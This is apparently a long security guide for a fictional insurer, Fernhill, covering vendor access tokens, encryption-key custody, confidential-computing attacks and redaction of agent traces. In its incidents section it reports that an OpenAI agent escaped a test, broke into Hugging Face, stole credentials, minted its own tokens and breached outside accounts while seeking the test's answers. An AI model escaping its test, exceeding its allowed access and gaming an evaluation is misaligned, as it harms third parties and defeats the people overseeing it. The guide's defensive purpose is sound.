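Cloud providers' own services can also become confused deputies. Suppose Fernhill lets AWS's logging service write records into a folder. If the rule names only the service, an outsider who knows the folder's name could set up the service in another account to write there, adding records of someone else's activity to Fernhill's log. AWS recommends adding a condition that names the account the service must be acting for.

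### Four incidents

In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of companies that kept data with Snowflake, a cloud data provider. The accounts didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. One attacker, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026. The U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* says that the attacks affected at least 165 companies and that at least 100 million of their customers suffered losses. The department doesn't name the provider, but Krebs on Security (2026) does. The Stack reports that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had previously had credentials exposed, in one case in November 2020. A 90-day limit on passwords would have made the oldest stolen ones useless, and a second factor would have helped with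 the newer ones. Second factors suit people better than programs, which need a workload identity instead.

Microsoft's AI researchers granted too much access when they published a link to some image-recognition models. The link opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. The security company Wiz found it in June 2023. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also allowed visitors to delete and overwrite files, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models that other people were downloading. The link was due to expire on October 5, 2021, but someone extended it to 2051 the next day. Microsoft canceled the link within two days of Wiz reporting it and found that it had exposed no customer data. Microsoft's own scanner had detected the link earlier, but the company mistook the warning for a false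 alarm.

Salesloft's customers had connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to their records at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer data. The connection relied on OAuth tokens that gave Drift standing access, and in August 2025 an intruder used stolen copies of them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the misuse began by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The intruder exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's tokens, including refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. An intruder who steals a refresh token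 can keep getting new access tokens even if each one is short-lived, so customers need to ask vendors about the lifetimes of both.

In July 2026, an intruder used an uploaded dataset to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers that run programs together), reaching internal datasets and several service credentials. The intruder was an AI agent from OpenAI that had escaped from a test and was apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 of its actions between July 9 and 13, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI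 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company concluded that the only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions.

This attack succeeded because the software that processed uploaded datasets had too much access. Stricter rules about who may connect would not have stopped it, since anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a filter limited the web addresses from which a dataset could load files but didn't cover files on the machine itself. The agent used that gap to read the machine's secrets. It later found a shared credential that a configuration error had given administrator rights over several clusters. Fernhill's storage vendor should give software that opens customers' files an identity that can read one file and write one result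 but can't access other systems.

The agent also found a way around short-lived tokens. According to noze, the agent first used a server's credentials to request fresh tokens, then found the key with which Hugging Face signed its identity tokens. With that key it could issue itself new valid tokens, so expiry times no longer offered protection. A customer should therefore ask its storage vendor where it keeps its signing keys and which programs can read them. Ideally, no program can, because the keys stay in separate hardware or in a service that signs tokens without releasing the key.

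Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reports that in the same episode the agents also used exposed login credentials to enter four accounts across four public services. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data.

### What the rules cost

Moving from keys to tokens takes engineering time, most of it spent finding out what existing programs do. Suppose Fernhill has 12 vendor connections, and an engineer needs three days to convert and test each one, then half a day each quarter to keep its rule up to date. The work takes 36 days initially and 24 days a year afterward. The vendor also has work to do, and a small vendor may not support workload identity at all. Fernhill would then have to keep using a key, with tight limits on folder and network, or find another vendor.

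These rules will break some jobs. At 10,000 traces an hour, the comparison program needs ten hours to read its folder, so it needs at least ten tokens. A program written for a permanent key may request one token when it starts and fail an hour later, with 90% of the folder unread. Its developers have to make it renew the token in time and resume where it stopped if a renewal fails. The network line causes failures too. If the vendor moves to new servers without telling Fernhill, the archive will refuse every request from them until someone adds the new addresses.

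Fernhill also becomes more dependent on the token service. If the service goes down, running jobs will stop as their tokens expire, whereas jobs with a stored key could continue. Tokens that last longer would let more jobs keep running through a short outage, but a stolen token would also work for longer.

Canceling old access can do more damage than introducing the new rule. Wiz explains that an Azure customer can cancel an account-level link only by replacing the key that signed it, which disables every other link signed with that key. Azure keeps no list of these links because it isn't involved in creating them. An engineer can look for them in the usage logs, but logging costs extra and shows only links in use, so a link for a yearly audit might not appear for months. Microsoft recommends tying links to a stored policy, which lets a customer cancel access to one container of files without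 replacing the account's keys.

Fernhill can avoid surprises by first running the new rule in a recording mode, where the old key keeps working and the enforcement point records each request the new rule would have refused. After a full monthly cycle, Fernhill can correct the rule and cancel the key. This leaves the key exposed for another month, so if it has already leaked, Fernhill should cancel it immediately, even if some jobs fail.

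Staff notice the wait for permission most. The monitoring vendor is in Fernhill's high tier, so a named engineer has to approve each new permission. If a run of claims starts failing on Friday evening and the engineer is away until Monday, the vendor has to wait all weekend to compare them with older traces. The rate line then adds ten hours to a transfer that could have taken less than three minutes. Engineers who face such delays tend to ask for broader rules with no end date, which would bring back standing access.

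Fernhill can approve some requests in advance. For example, its policy decision point could grant access to one day's folder for 24 hours whenever an incident record is open, and notify the engineer at the same time. An intruder inside the vendor might trigger this by reporting a false incident, so Fernhill should accept only records that its own staff or systems create and limit how many folders can be opened in a week.

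Fernhill doesn't have to convert every connection at once. If three of the 12 are in the high tier, converting those first takes nine engineer-days and covers the vendors that could do the most harm. For a low-tier vendor that reads a folder of invented test claims, a 90-day key that opens only that folder may be good enough.

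## Deciding who holds the encryption keys

Fernhill's access rules don't restrict the storage vendor's administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the vendor's servers, because both can reach the files without passing through the enforcement point. Encryption can stop both from reading the files because it changes the files themselves. Anyone who copies an encrypted trace without its key gets ciphertext, which looks like random bytes.

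Most storage vendors encrypt the data they store, usually with keys they also hold. This protects Fernhill against disk theft. It would not have helped Snowflake's customers in 2024, because the attackers logged in with valid passwords, and the service decrypts data for anyone who does. A policy that only requires stored data to be encrypted therefore leaves out the main decision, which is who holds the keys.

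### Envelope encryption

Large storage services generally use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the files and a master key encrypts the data key. For one day's folder at Fernhill, it works like this:

1. Fernhill's software generates a random 32-byte data key, d, and encrypts the day's traces with it.
2. The software sends d to a key service, which encrypts it with the master key, m, and returns the result, called the wrapped key.
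3. The software stores the wrapped key beside the traces and erases its own copy of d.
4. To read a trace later, a program sends the wrapped key to the key service. The service checks whether the program may use m, unwraps d and returns it.
5. The program decrypts the trace with d.

The archive holds the traces encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a master key. Someone who steals both still needs the master key to read the traces, and it never leaves the key service. Many services keep the master key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them.

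With two layers of keys, changing the master key takes little computation. Fernhill has 100 folders, so it only has to re-encrypt 100 data keys, or 3,200 bytes, rather than the 2 terabytes of traces. If a data key leaks, Fernhill has to re-encrypt that folder's 20 gigabytes, but the other 99 folders stay safe. Separate data keys also support the folder line in Fernhill's access rule, since a program that receives the key for September 15 can't decrypt the folder for September 16.

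### Four arrangements

With vendor-managed keys, the storage vendor runs the key service and decides who can use it. With customer-managed keys, the vendor still runs the service, but Fernhill sets the rules for its own master key and can disable the key. Fernhill can also keep the master key outside the vendor's systems, in its own key service, which the vendor must contact to unwrap each data key. Or it can encrypt the traces before upload and never give the vendor a usable key.

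| Who can read the data | In ordinary running | After theft of a vendor administrator's login | Under a legal order to the vendor | After Fernhill withdraws the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-managed keys | The vendor's service and any staff the vendor allows | The intruder, as far as the login reaches | The authorities; the vendor can decrypt everything | No change; Fernhill has no key to withdraw |
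| Customer-managed keys inside the vendor's service | The vendor's service, under Fernhill's key rules | The intruder, if the key rules admit that login | The authorities, while the key is active | Nobody, if the vendor's service obeys |
| Keys outside the vendor | The vendor's service, whenever Fernhill's key service agrees | The intruder, for folders whose keys Fernhill's service unwraps | The authorities, for the same folders | Nobody, once the vendor's temporary copies of data keys expire |
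| Encryption before upload | Fernhill and anyone it gives a key | Nobody; the intruder gets ciphertext | Nobody; the vendor has only ciphertext | Nobody; the vendor never could |

Customer-managed keys improve on vendor-managed keys less than the name suggests, because the vendor still runs the software that enforces Fernhill's key rules. An intruder with deep enough control of that software could ignore the rules. Fernhill does gain a record of each use of the key and a way to cut off access to the whole archive at once, which is useful when a contract ends.

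A key service outside the vendor lets Fernhill refuse the vendor's requests to unwrap data keys. For example, the service can unwrap at most three keys a day and raise an alarm at the fourth request. But it can't check why the vendor wants a folder, so it will still approve requests made by an intruder or under a legal order if they fit the normal pattern. The vendor's servers also hold the data key and the readable traces while they process a request.

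Withdrawing a key does not protect traces that someone has already decrypted and copied. None of the four arrangements protects against an order addressed to Fernhill itself, because Fernhill can always decrypt its own files.

Encrypting data before upload protects it from the vendor only if the vendor's software can't read the unencrypted originals. An update to the storage vendor's upload program, for example, could make it send unencrypted copies. Fernhill's own code should therefore encrypt each trace before handing it over, and the upload program should run under an account that can't read the originals. The vendor can still see file names, sizes and times, which may show how many claims Fernhill handles each day. It can also delete the archive, so Fernhill needs a second copy elsewhere.

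### The cost of holding the key

A company that loses its master key loses everything the key protects, and a vendor that never had the key can't help. Fernhill should keep a recovery copy offline, split among five officers so that rebuilding it takes any three of them. It should use that copy to restore a folder once a year, since people often discover a faulty backup only when they need it. The key service should also delay any key deletion by several weeks, because an intruder who can delete the master key could otherwise destroy 2 terabytes of data with one command.

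An outside key service adds a second point of failure. If it runs 99.9% of the time, it will be down for nearly nine hours a year, and during those hours the vendor can't open any folder whose data key it doesn't already have.

The vendor also can't search ciphertext for a claimant's name, scan it for malicious files or compress it. Fernhill can compress traces before encrypting them and keep its own index of which claim is in which folder. To answer a question the index doesn't cover, such as which traces mention a certain drug, Fernhill would have to download and decrypt the whole archive. The problem is worse for a vendor that hosts embeddings for search, because comparing embeddings is the service it sells.

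### Why AI work needs readable data

A vendor can store a file without reading it, but most AI work requires reading the contents. Training adjusts a model's weights based on the words or pixels in each example. Running a model multiplies numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, and a monitoring product has to read a trace to locate where an agent went wrong.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. Multi-party computation splits a job among several providers so that none of them sees the data unless enough of them collude. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security review of a Google system, judged both methods impractical for AI. The methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more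 computation. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, practical inference (running a trained model) must use readable data, and users must trust whoever makes the hardware.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing limits who can read data while it is being processed. A processor sets aside a region of memory, encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks access from the rest of the machine. The region often holds a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can start and stop a protected one but shouldn't be able to read its memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

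The customer also needs to know that its data is going to such a region and that the right software is running there. Attestation supplies this in the form of a signed statement from the hardware. Suppose Fernhill's monitoring vendor runs its comparison program this way:

1. The vendor starts the program in a protected virtual machine. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the measured software changes.
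2. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. Fernhill's key service sends a random number. The hardware signs a report containing that number, the measurement, the firmware version and the program's public key.
4. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It compares the measurement with the version that Fernhill approved, and confirms that nobody has turned on debugging, which would let the host read the memory. The random number shows that the report is new.
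5. If every check passes, the key service encrypts the data key for September 15 with the program's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the traces inside the protected region.

The key service acts as a policy decision point here, and attestation gives it better evidence than a credential would. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same sequence as a way to protect a model from the company whose machines run it. The model's owner releases the key only after attestation succeeds, and the weights become readable only inside protected memory.

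AI work also needs protection on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in which the user's software requests reports from both the main processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU before it sends anything.

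Whoever decides which measurements to accept controls the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats making this decision as a separate role. It would keep production model keys away from the supplier of the confidential-computing software unless that supplier explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. If Fernhill's monitoring vendor set the accepted measurements for its own program, Fernhill would again be relying on the vendor's word.

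The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code loaded, but that code may still be faulty. A comparison program that writes claimants' medical letters to an ordinary log would pass every check above, so someone Fernhill trusts has to inspect the program. Each update changes the measurement and needs a new approval, so a vendor that releases a new version every week creates 52 approvals a year.

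### Deployments in AI products

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from phones. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes protected virtual machines on AMD processors and a hardened version of Google's AI chips. Servers receive the credentials they need to join the system only after passing attestation, and they check each other before passing data on. Administrators can't open a command line on these servers, even in an emergency. Google also blocks user data from leaving through monitoring, logs or crash records unless a specific rule permits it. Without that restriction, an ordinary monitoring tool could carry readable prompts out of the protected region.

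Google says the data is available to nobody but the user, "including Google." Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group, a security firm hired by Google, spent 100 person-days on their review and found strong protection against a single rogue employee. But they found that Google as an organization could still expose data, for example by making its central authorization system approve a modified server that copied everything. They considered this power unavoidable because Google also designs the AI chips, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. The review excluded the underlying AMD-based platform.

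At launch, outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence. Google published fingerprints of the server software and said a later release would let experts examine the evidence. An attestation system that only its operator can check helps the operator control its staff but is much less useful to customers.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers a product called Model Vault Encrypted that runs models in protected virtual machines. Intel's attestation service, rather than the cloud operator, checks the machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* covers protecting model weights as well as users' data, but it describes technology that the company was still researching and building.

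*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 70% odds that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. It also argues that a subpoena could not force the provider to reveal users' queries. The NCC Group review gives a reason to doubt a claim this strong, because a provider that can approve a modified server could also do so under a legal order, if a court had the power to demand it.

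### Physical attacks on the hardware

Two groups of researchers published three physical attacks on protected memory in 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for an attack called Battering RAM. KU Leuven put its cost at under 50 euros and listed data center maintenance staff among those who could install it. The board redirects memory addresses, which let the team reach protected data on both Intel and AMD servers. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observes memory traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap both targeted DDR4, an older type of memory.

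The group behind WireTap then extended its listening attack to DDR5, the memory type in current servers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). The group spent under $1,000 on secondhand equipment, while earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to steer the chosen data past the interposer.

Chuang and colleagues exploited deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what some ciphertexts stand for can build a dictionary and use it to decode matching ciphertexts later. The researchers recovered an Intel processor's signing key by watching it sign one attestation report, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign false reports on any computer, including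 one with no protected memory. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU report from a different machine as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work unprotected.

The forged report does more damage to a customer than the eavesdropping. Fernhill's key service doesn't inspect the server directly, so it would find a valid signature and the approved measurement in the forged report and send the data key to the attacker.

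Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that when an attacker has physical access, this type of encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws, and recommended an optional integrity mode on newer chips for more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in current processors.

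*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more practical device. Its parts cost $159, it runs at full memory speed, and someone can install it in minutes during a single visit. After that, the attacker works entirely through software. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to alter data on a fully updated TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read it.

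Under Intel's default settings, De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch a running virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode, which blocks this attack. Even in that mode, an attacker can start a malicious virtual machine and give it the measurement of a trusted one. The stronger mode therefore protects a machine that is already working on Fernhill's traces, but Fernhill could still send the key to an impostor.

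| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Control of the server's software; a device on DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Control of the server's software; a device on DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, including one that signs Intel attestation reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software; one short visit to a DDR5 server | $159 | Protected memory in Intel's default mode; forged reports in both modes |

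An attack that requires plugging in a circuit board can't be carried out over the internet, so guarded data centers resist it better, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list data center insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to gain physical access, and a customer might adopt confidential computing to protect against those same threats.

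Attestation alone also doesn't show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second report, signed by the cloud provider, that ties the protected virtual machine to hardware in that provider's data centers. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter check, in which the customer lists individual processors in known locations and releases encryption keys only to those. If Fernhill kept such a list, an attacker who extracted a signing key from their own computer couldn't use it to obtain Fernhill's encryption keys.

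### Attacks without a device

Several attacks published in 2026 need no interposer. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used software alone to mislead AMD's security processor during start-up and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) reached the same result through a separate flaw. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, plus an attached device such as a graphics card. In tests on one current AMD chip, the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Skyfall, made public in the same week of November, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

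AMD's design is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so the company is repairing these flaws. It issued a first set of fixes dated August 12 and planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Cloud providers then have to install the firmware. Fernhill's key service can refuse any machine whose report shows older firmware, but reports from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors may give a false version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind those chips' signing keys with software alone, so Fernhill should exclude that generation.

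The connection to a protected machine can be insecure even when the hardware works. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a method that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can show the customer a genuine server's attestation report while the customer's data goes to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

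Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a stolen login, as long as the firmware is current. It only makes an attack harder and riskier for an operator willing to tamper with its own servers, and by less than its makers' marketing implies.

### Choosing by type of data

Who should hold the keys depends mainly on whether the vendor has to read the data to do its job. If it doesn't, the company should encrypt the data before upload. If it does, the company should keep the master key outside the vendor's systems when a leak would do more harm than an outage, and otherwise use a customer-managed key. If the vendor's machines process something whose theft the company could not undo, such as model weights, the company should also use confidential computing.

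| Data | Must the vendor read it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, invented test claims | Makes no difference | Vendor-managed keys |
| Backups, checkpoints, the trace archive | No | Encryption before upload, with a tested recovery copy of the key |
| Private training data on a rented cluster | During training | Keys outside the vendor, switched on for each training run |
| Embeddings that the vendor searches | Yes | Customer-managed keys, with the same care as the original text |
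| Traces at the monitoring vendor | Yes | Customer-managed keys if the vendor offers them, and redaction before sending |
| Weights running on another firm's machines | While the model runs | Confidential computing, with keys released only to listed machines in a named data center |

For the last row, Fernhill's policy should also name the person who can stop key release. When researchers publish a new way to forge reports, that person can withhold new keys until the fix is in place. Machines that already hold a key will keep working with it, so the vendor has to shut them down.

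## Reducing what monitoring vendors receive and keep

A monitoring vendor has to read Fernhill's traces to find faults in them, so encryption can't hide the contents from the vendor. Fernhill can still decide which parts of a trace leave its systems and how long the vendor keeps them. It now sends a full copy of every trace, 100,000 a day, and the vendor holds 3 million at any time.

### Why a trace is more sensitive than an ordinary log

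A web server's log entry typically records the time of a request, the address it came from, the page and whether the request succeeded, which takes about 200 bytes. Fernhill's average trace is 1,000 times larger because it also holds the text the agent read and wrote, including any documents it retrieved.

Credentials often enter traces through tools' replies. They also often enter through error reports, because many programs save the complete failed request, including the header that carries the key. In 2026, an intruder used unredacted credentials from the traces of Cursor, a maker of coding software.

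Traces also bypass restrictions that apply elsewhere. Fernhill's claims database may let only a few employees open medical letters, but an engineer at the vendor who opens a trace to see why a tool was slow can read the letter too. Here is one step of a trace, before and after the controls described below:

```
What the agent recorded
claimant    Maria Lindqvist, policy 482117903
document    full text of a letter from her surgeon
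request     claims database, with the working key
result      timeout after 30 seconds

What the vendor receives
claimant    C-71F0
document    medical letter, 2 pages
request     claims database, key label "claims-db v4"
result      timeout after 30 seconds
```

The vendor can still see from the second version that the database timed out, but it cannot work out why the agent misread the letter.

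### Leaving data out

A vendor can't leak data it never received. In November 2025, an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyze visits to its website for software developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account IDs. The incident exposed no prompts, responses, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI had presumably never sent Mixpanel that data, since analyzing website visits didn't require it. The stolen details were still useful for phishing, in which a message imitates a trusted sender, and OpenAI warned users about it.

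Mixpanel became aware of the intrusion on November 9 and told OpenAI that it was investigating. OpenAI received the affected dataset 16 days later, on November 25, and announced the incident the next day. It also stopped using Mixpanel. A customer can't eliminate such a delay, but it can keep its own list of the fields it sends each vendor. It can then work out on the first day the most an intruder could have taken, even before it knows whose records are involved.

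Fernhill should send the vendor only the fields on an approved list. If it listed the fields to block instead, any new field added by a software update would go to the vendor automatically. Timings, error codes, tool names and model versions are enough to explain many slow or failed requests. Fernhill can also keep credentials out of traces by having a separate program attach them after the agent writes its request, so the agent never receives them.

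This slows Fernhill's engineers down, because they have to retrieve the full trace from the encrypted archive when a fault depends on the text of a letter. If 30 faults a day need this and each takes ten extra minutes, that adds five hours of work a day.

### Redacting at capture

Redaction removes secrets or personal details from a record before anyone stores or sends it. Fernhill should redact traces inside the program that creates them. Some monitoring products can redact records on arrival, but by then the vendor has received the original, and an intruder on its servers may have copied it. Searching stored traces for keys happens even later, when the keys may already be in backups.

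Most redactors look for patterns. The ID of a long-term AWS key, for example, is "AKIA" followed by 16 characters. Passwords have no fixed pattern, so Fernhill should also compare each trace with the secrets it has issued. This catches known secrets in plain text, but misses any that a program has encoded or split between two fields. Finding names and diagnoses usually requires a language model or another classifier, which makes more mistakes.

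A redactor that deletes a key can hide why a login failed, since the agent may have used an old key. Replacing the key with a label such as "claims-db v4" preserves that evidence. Redactors also remove harmless text, such as a part number that resembles a password. A redactor that does this in 1 in 1,000 traces damages 100 of Fernhill's traces a day.

Credentials that get past a redactor can spread widely and keep working. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan dated June 2026 by Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked keys. The company searched all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. These included 8,594 database logins and 223 GitHub tokens that gave write access to their owners' code.

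Someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's working AWS key into a chatbot, and a public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange. Copies of that collection then spread the key to about 18 places, and deleting the original conversation would not have removed it from any of them.

Many of the credentials gave access to little of value. The database names often suggested tutorials and side projects, and the median database cluster reachable with a MongoDB login, one common type, held only 2.8 megabytes. Public datasets also differ from private traces, so Fernhill can't use the scan to estimate how many keys its own traces contain. But of the 6,802 MongoDB logins Ayrey reports on, 6,121 still worked, which suggests that Fernhill shouldn't count on leaked credentials expiring before someone finds them.

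### The arithmetic of redaction

Few of Fernhill's traces contain live keys, but a company whose agents write software or manage servers might do much worse. Let N be the number of traces, p the share that contain a live credential, and r the share of those that the redactor cleans. The expected number of traces that still contain a live credential is

N × p × (1 − r)

If 1 in 10,000 traces holds a live credential, 10 million traces include 1,000 that do. A redactor that catches 99% of these misses 10. To expect fewer than one miss, the company needs a redactor that catches more than 99.9%.

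A credential can still get through when the expected number of misses is below one. If the redactor catches 99.9% of credentials, the expected number of misses is one, and the chance that at least one credential gets through is about 63% if the misses are independent. For a 95% chance that none get through, the redactor has to catch about 99.995%.

A redactor that doesn't recognize a new type of key will miss every copy of it, so misses often aren't independent. Even when they are, repeated keys are a problem, because an intruder needs only one copy. If a key appears in 50 traces and the redactor has a 99% chance of catching each copy, the chance that at least one survives is about 40%.

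Fernhill can measure r by planting fake credentials in test traces. If the redactor catches all 300 fakes, Fernhill can be about 95% confident that the redactor catches more than 99% of credentials like them. The same confidence in 99.9% requires about 3,000 catches without a miss. The fakes must appear in the same formats and places as real credentials, including error messages and encoded files, or the test will measure only the easy cases.

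### Replacing identifiers, sampling and deleting

The vendor needs some details only to tell claimants apart. Fernhill can replace each name and policy number with a code, such as C-71F0, and keep the table that links codes to people. The vendor can then see that one claimant's requests failed four times without knowing who that person is.

The code should be random, even though a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the policy number, would let Fernhill do without a table. Anyone with the hashes could recover the policy numbers, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and an ordinary graphics card can calculate a simple hash of each in about a second. Even a random code doesn't guarantee anonymity, since an unredacted letter may describe a rare illness and a small town.

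Replacing names with codes makes some faults harder to diagnose. If an agent fails whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, the vendor sees failures that look unrelated, and an engineer has to look up the names to find the cause. Support staff also need the table that matches codes to names when a claimant calls, so Fernhill has to protect the table as carefully as the names.

Sampling reduces the number of traces the vendor receives. Fernhill could send every trace that ended in an error and 5% of the rest. If 2% of each day's 100,000 traces end in errors, the vendor receives those 2,000 and 4,900 others, or about 7% of the total. Fernhill has to hold each trace until the agent finishes, because it can't know earlier whether the trace will end in an error.

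A vendor that receives only a sample is most likely to miss faults that don't look like errors. If an agent handling 100,000 claims a day pays the wrong amount in 1 of every 20,000 and reports success, a vendor with full copies receives five examples a day. A vendor with a 5% sample receives about one every four days and may take weeks to notice a pattern.

These rules are easier to apply in a collector, a program on Fernhill's own servers that receives every trace and forwards only the permitted parts. The program that creates the trace should still redact it first, but the collector can check for anything that program missed. The collector also gives Fernhill one place to list the approved fields, record what it sent and stop sending data. Without a collector, each agent sends records directly to the vendor, and engineers have to update every agent when a rule changes.

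Fernhill has to maintain the collector and decide what it should do when redaction fails. If the collector forwards traces anyway, the vendor receives unredacted text. If it holds them back, engineers lose the vendor's help, possibly during an outage. Fernhill can compromise by forwarding only timings and error codes until redaction works again. Because every trace passes through the collector, few employees should be able to log in to it.

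The last control is to have the vendor delete traces on a schedule. A shorter retention period leaves fewer traces for an intruder to steal, although it can't undo a theft that has already happened. The schedule has to cover the vendor's backups, search indexes and test sets as well as its main database. The table is based on the assumptions that 1 trace in 10,000 contains a live credential and that the redactor catches 99% of these credentials.

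| What the vendor holds | Traces | Traces with a live credential before redaction | Expected number after redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces for 100 days | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| All traces for 30 days | 3 million | 300 | 3 |
| All traces for 7 days | 700,000 | 70 | 0.7 |
| The sample above, for 7 days | 48,300 | About 5 | 0.05 |

With sampling and a seven-day limit, even an imperfect redactor brings the expected number well below one. The figure in the last row may be too low, because Fernhill sends every trace that ended in an error, and those may contain more credentials than average.

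Early deletion causes the most trouble when people report problems late. A claimant may dispute a decision after six weeks, when the vendor has already deleted its copy. Fernhill still has the full trace in its archive, but its engineers will have to investigate without the vendor's analysis.

### The Dragos experiment

These controls are less effective for prompts that go to Fernhill's model provider and screening vendor. An agent can't assess a medical letter unless the model receives the letter. Customers of such vendors often rely on a promise of zero data retention.

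Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happened to prompts between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that the company put canary credentials in two million prompts. A canary credential is a fake secret planted so that any use of it reveals a leak. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that each secret appeared in exactly one request, so its use identified the route that had leaked it. The canaries included AWS keys for empty accounts, and each prompt also contained unique web links.

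Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services, including inference providers, which run models for other companies. It found evidence that attackers had broken into at least three of these providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

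In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tried some within hours, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS, searching for stored secrets and attempting to create new users. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived, before the provider's retention settings could matter. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen at the other two providers carried a zero-data-retention flag.

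Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered access to models at the lowest prices and collected customers' prompts by turning on logging. One seller in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. A key that the seller tested had come through a router, a service that passes requests on to other companies. The router had sent the key to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

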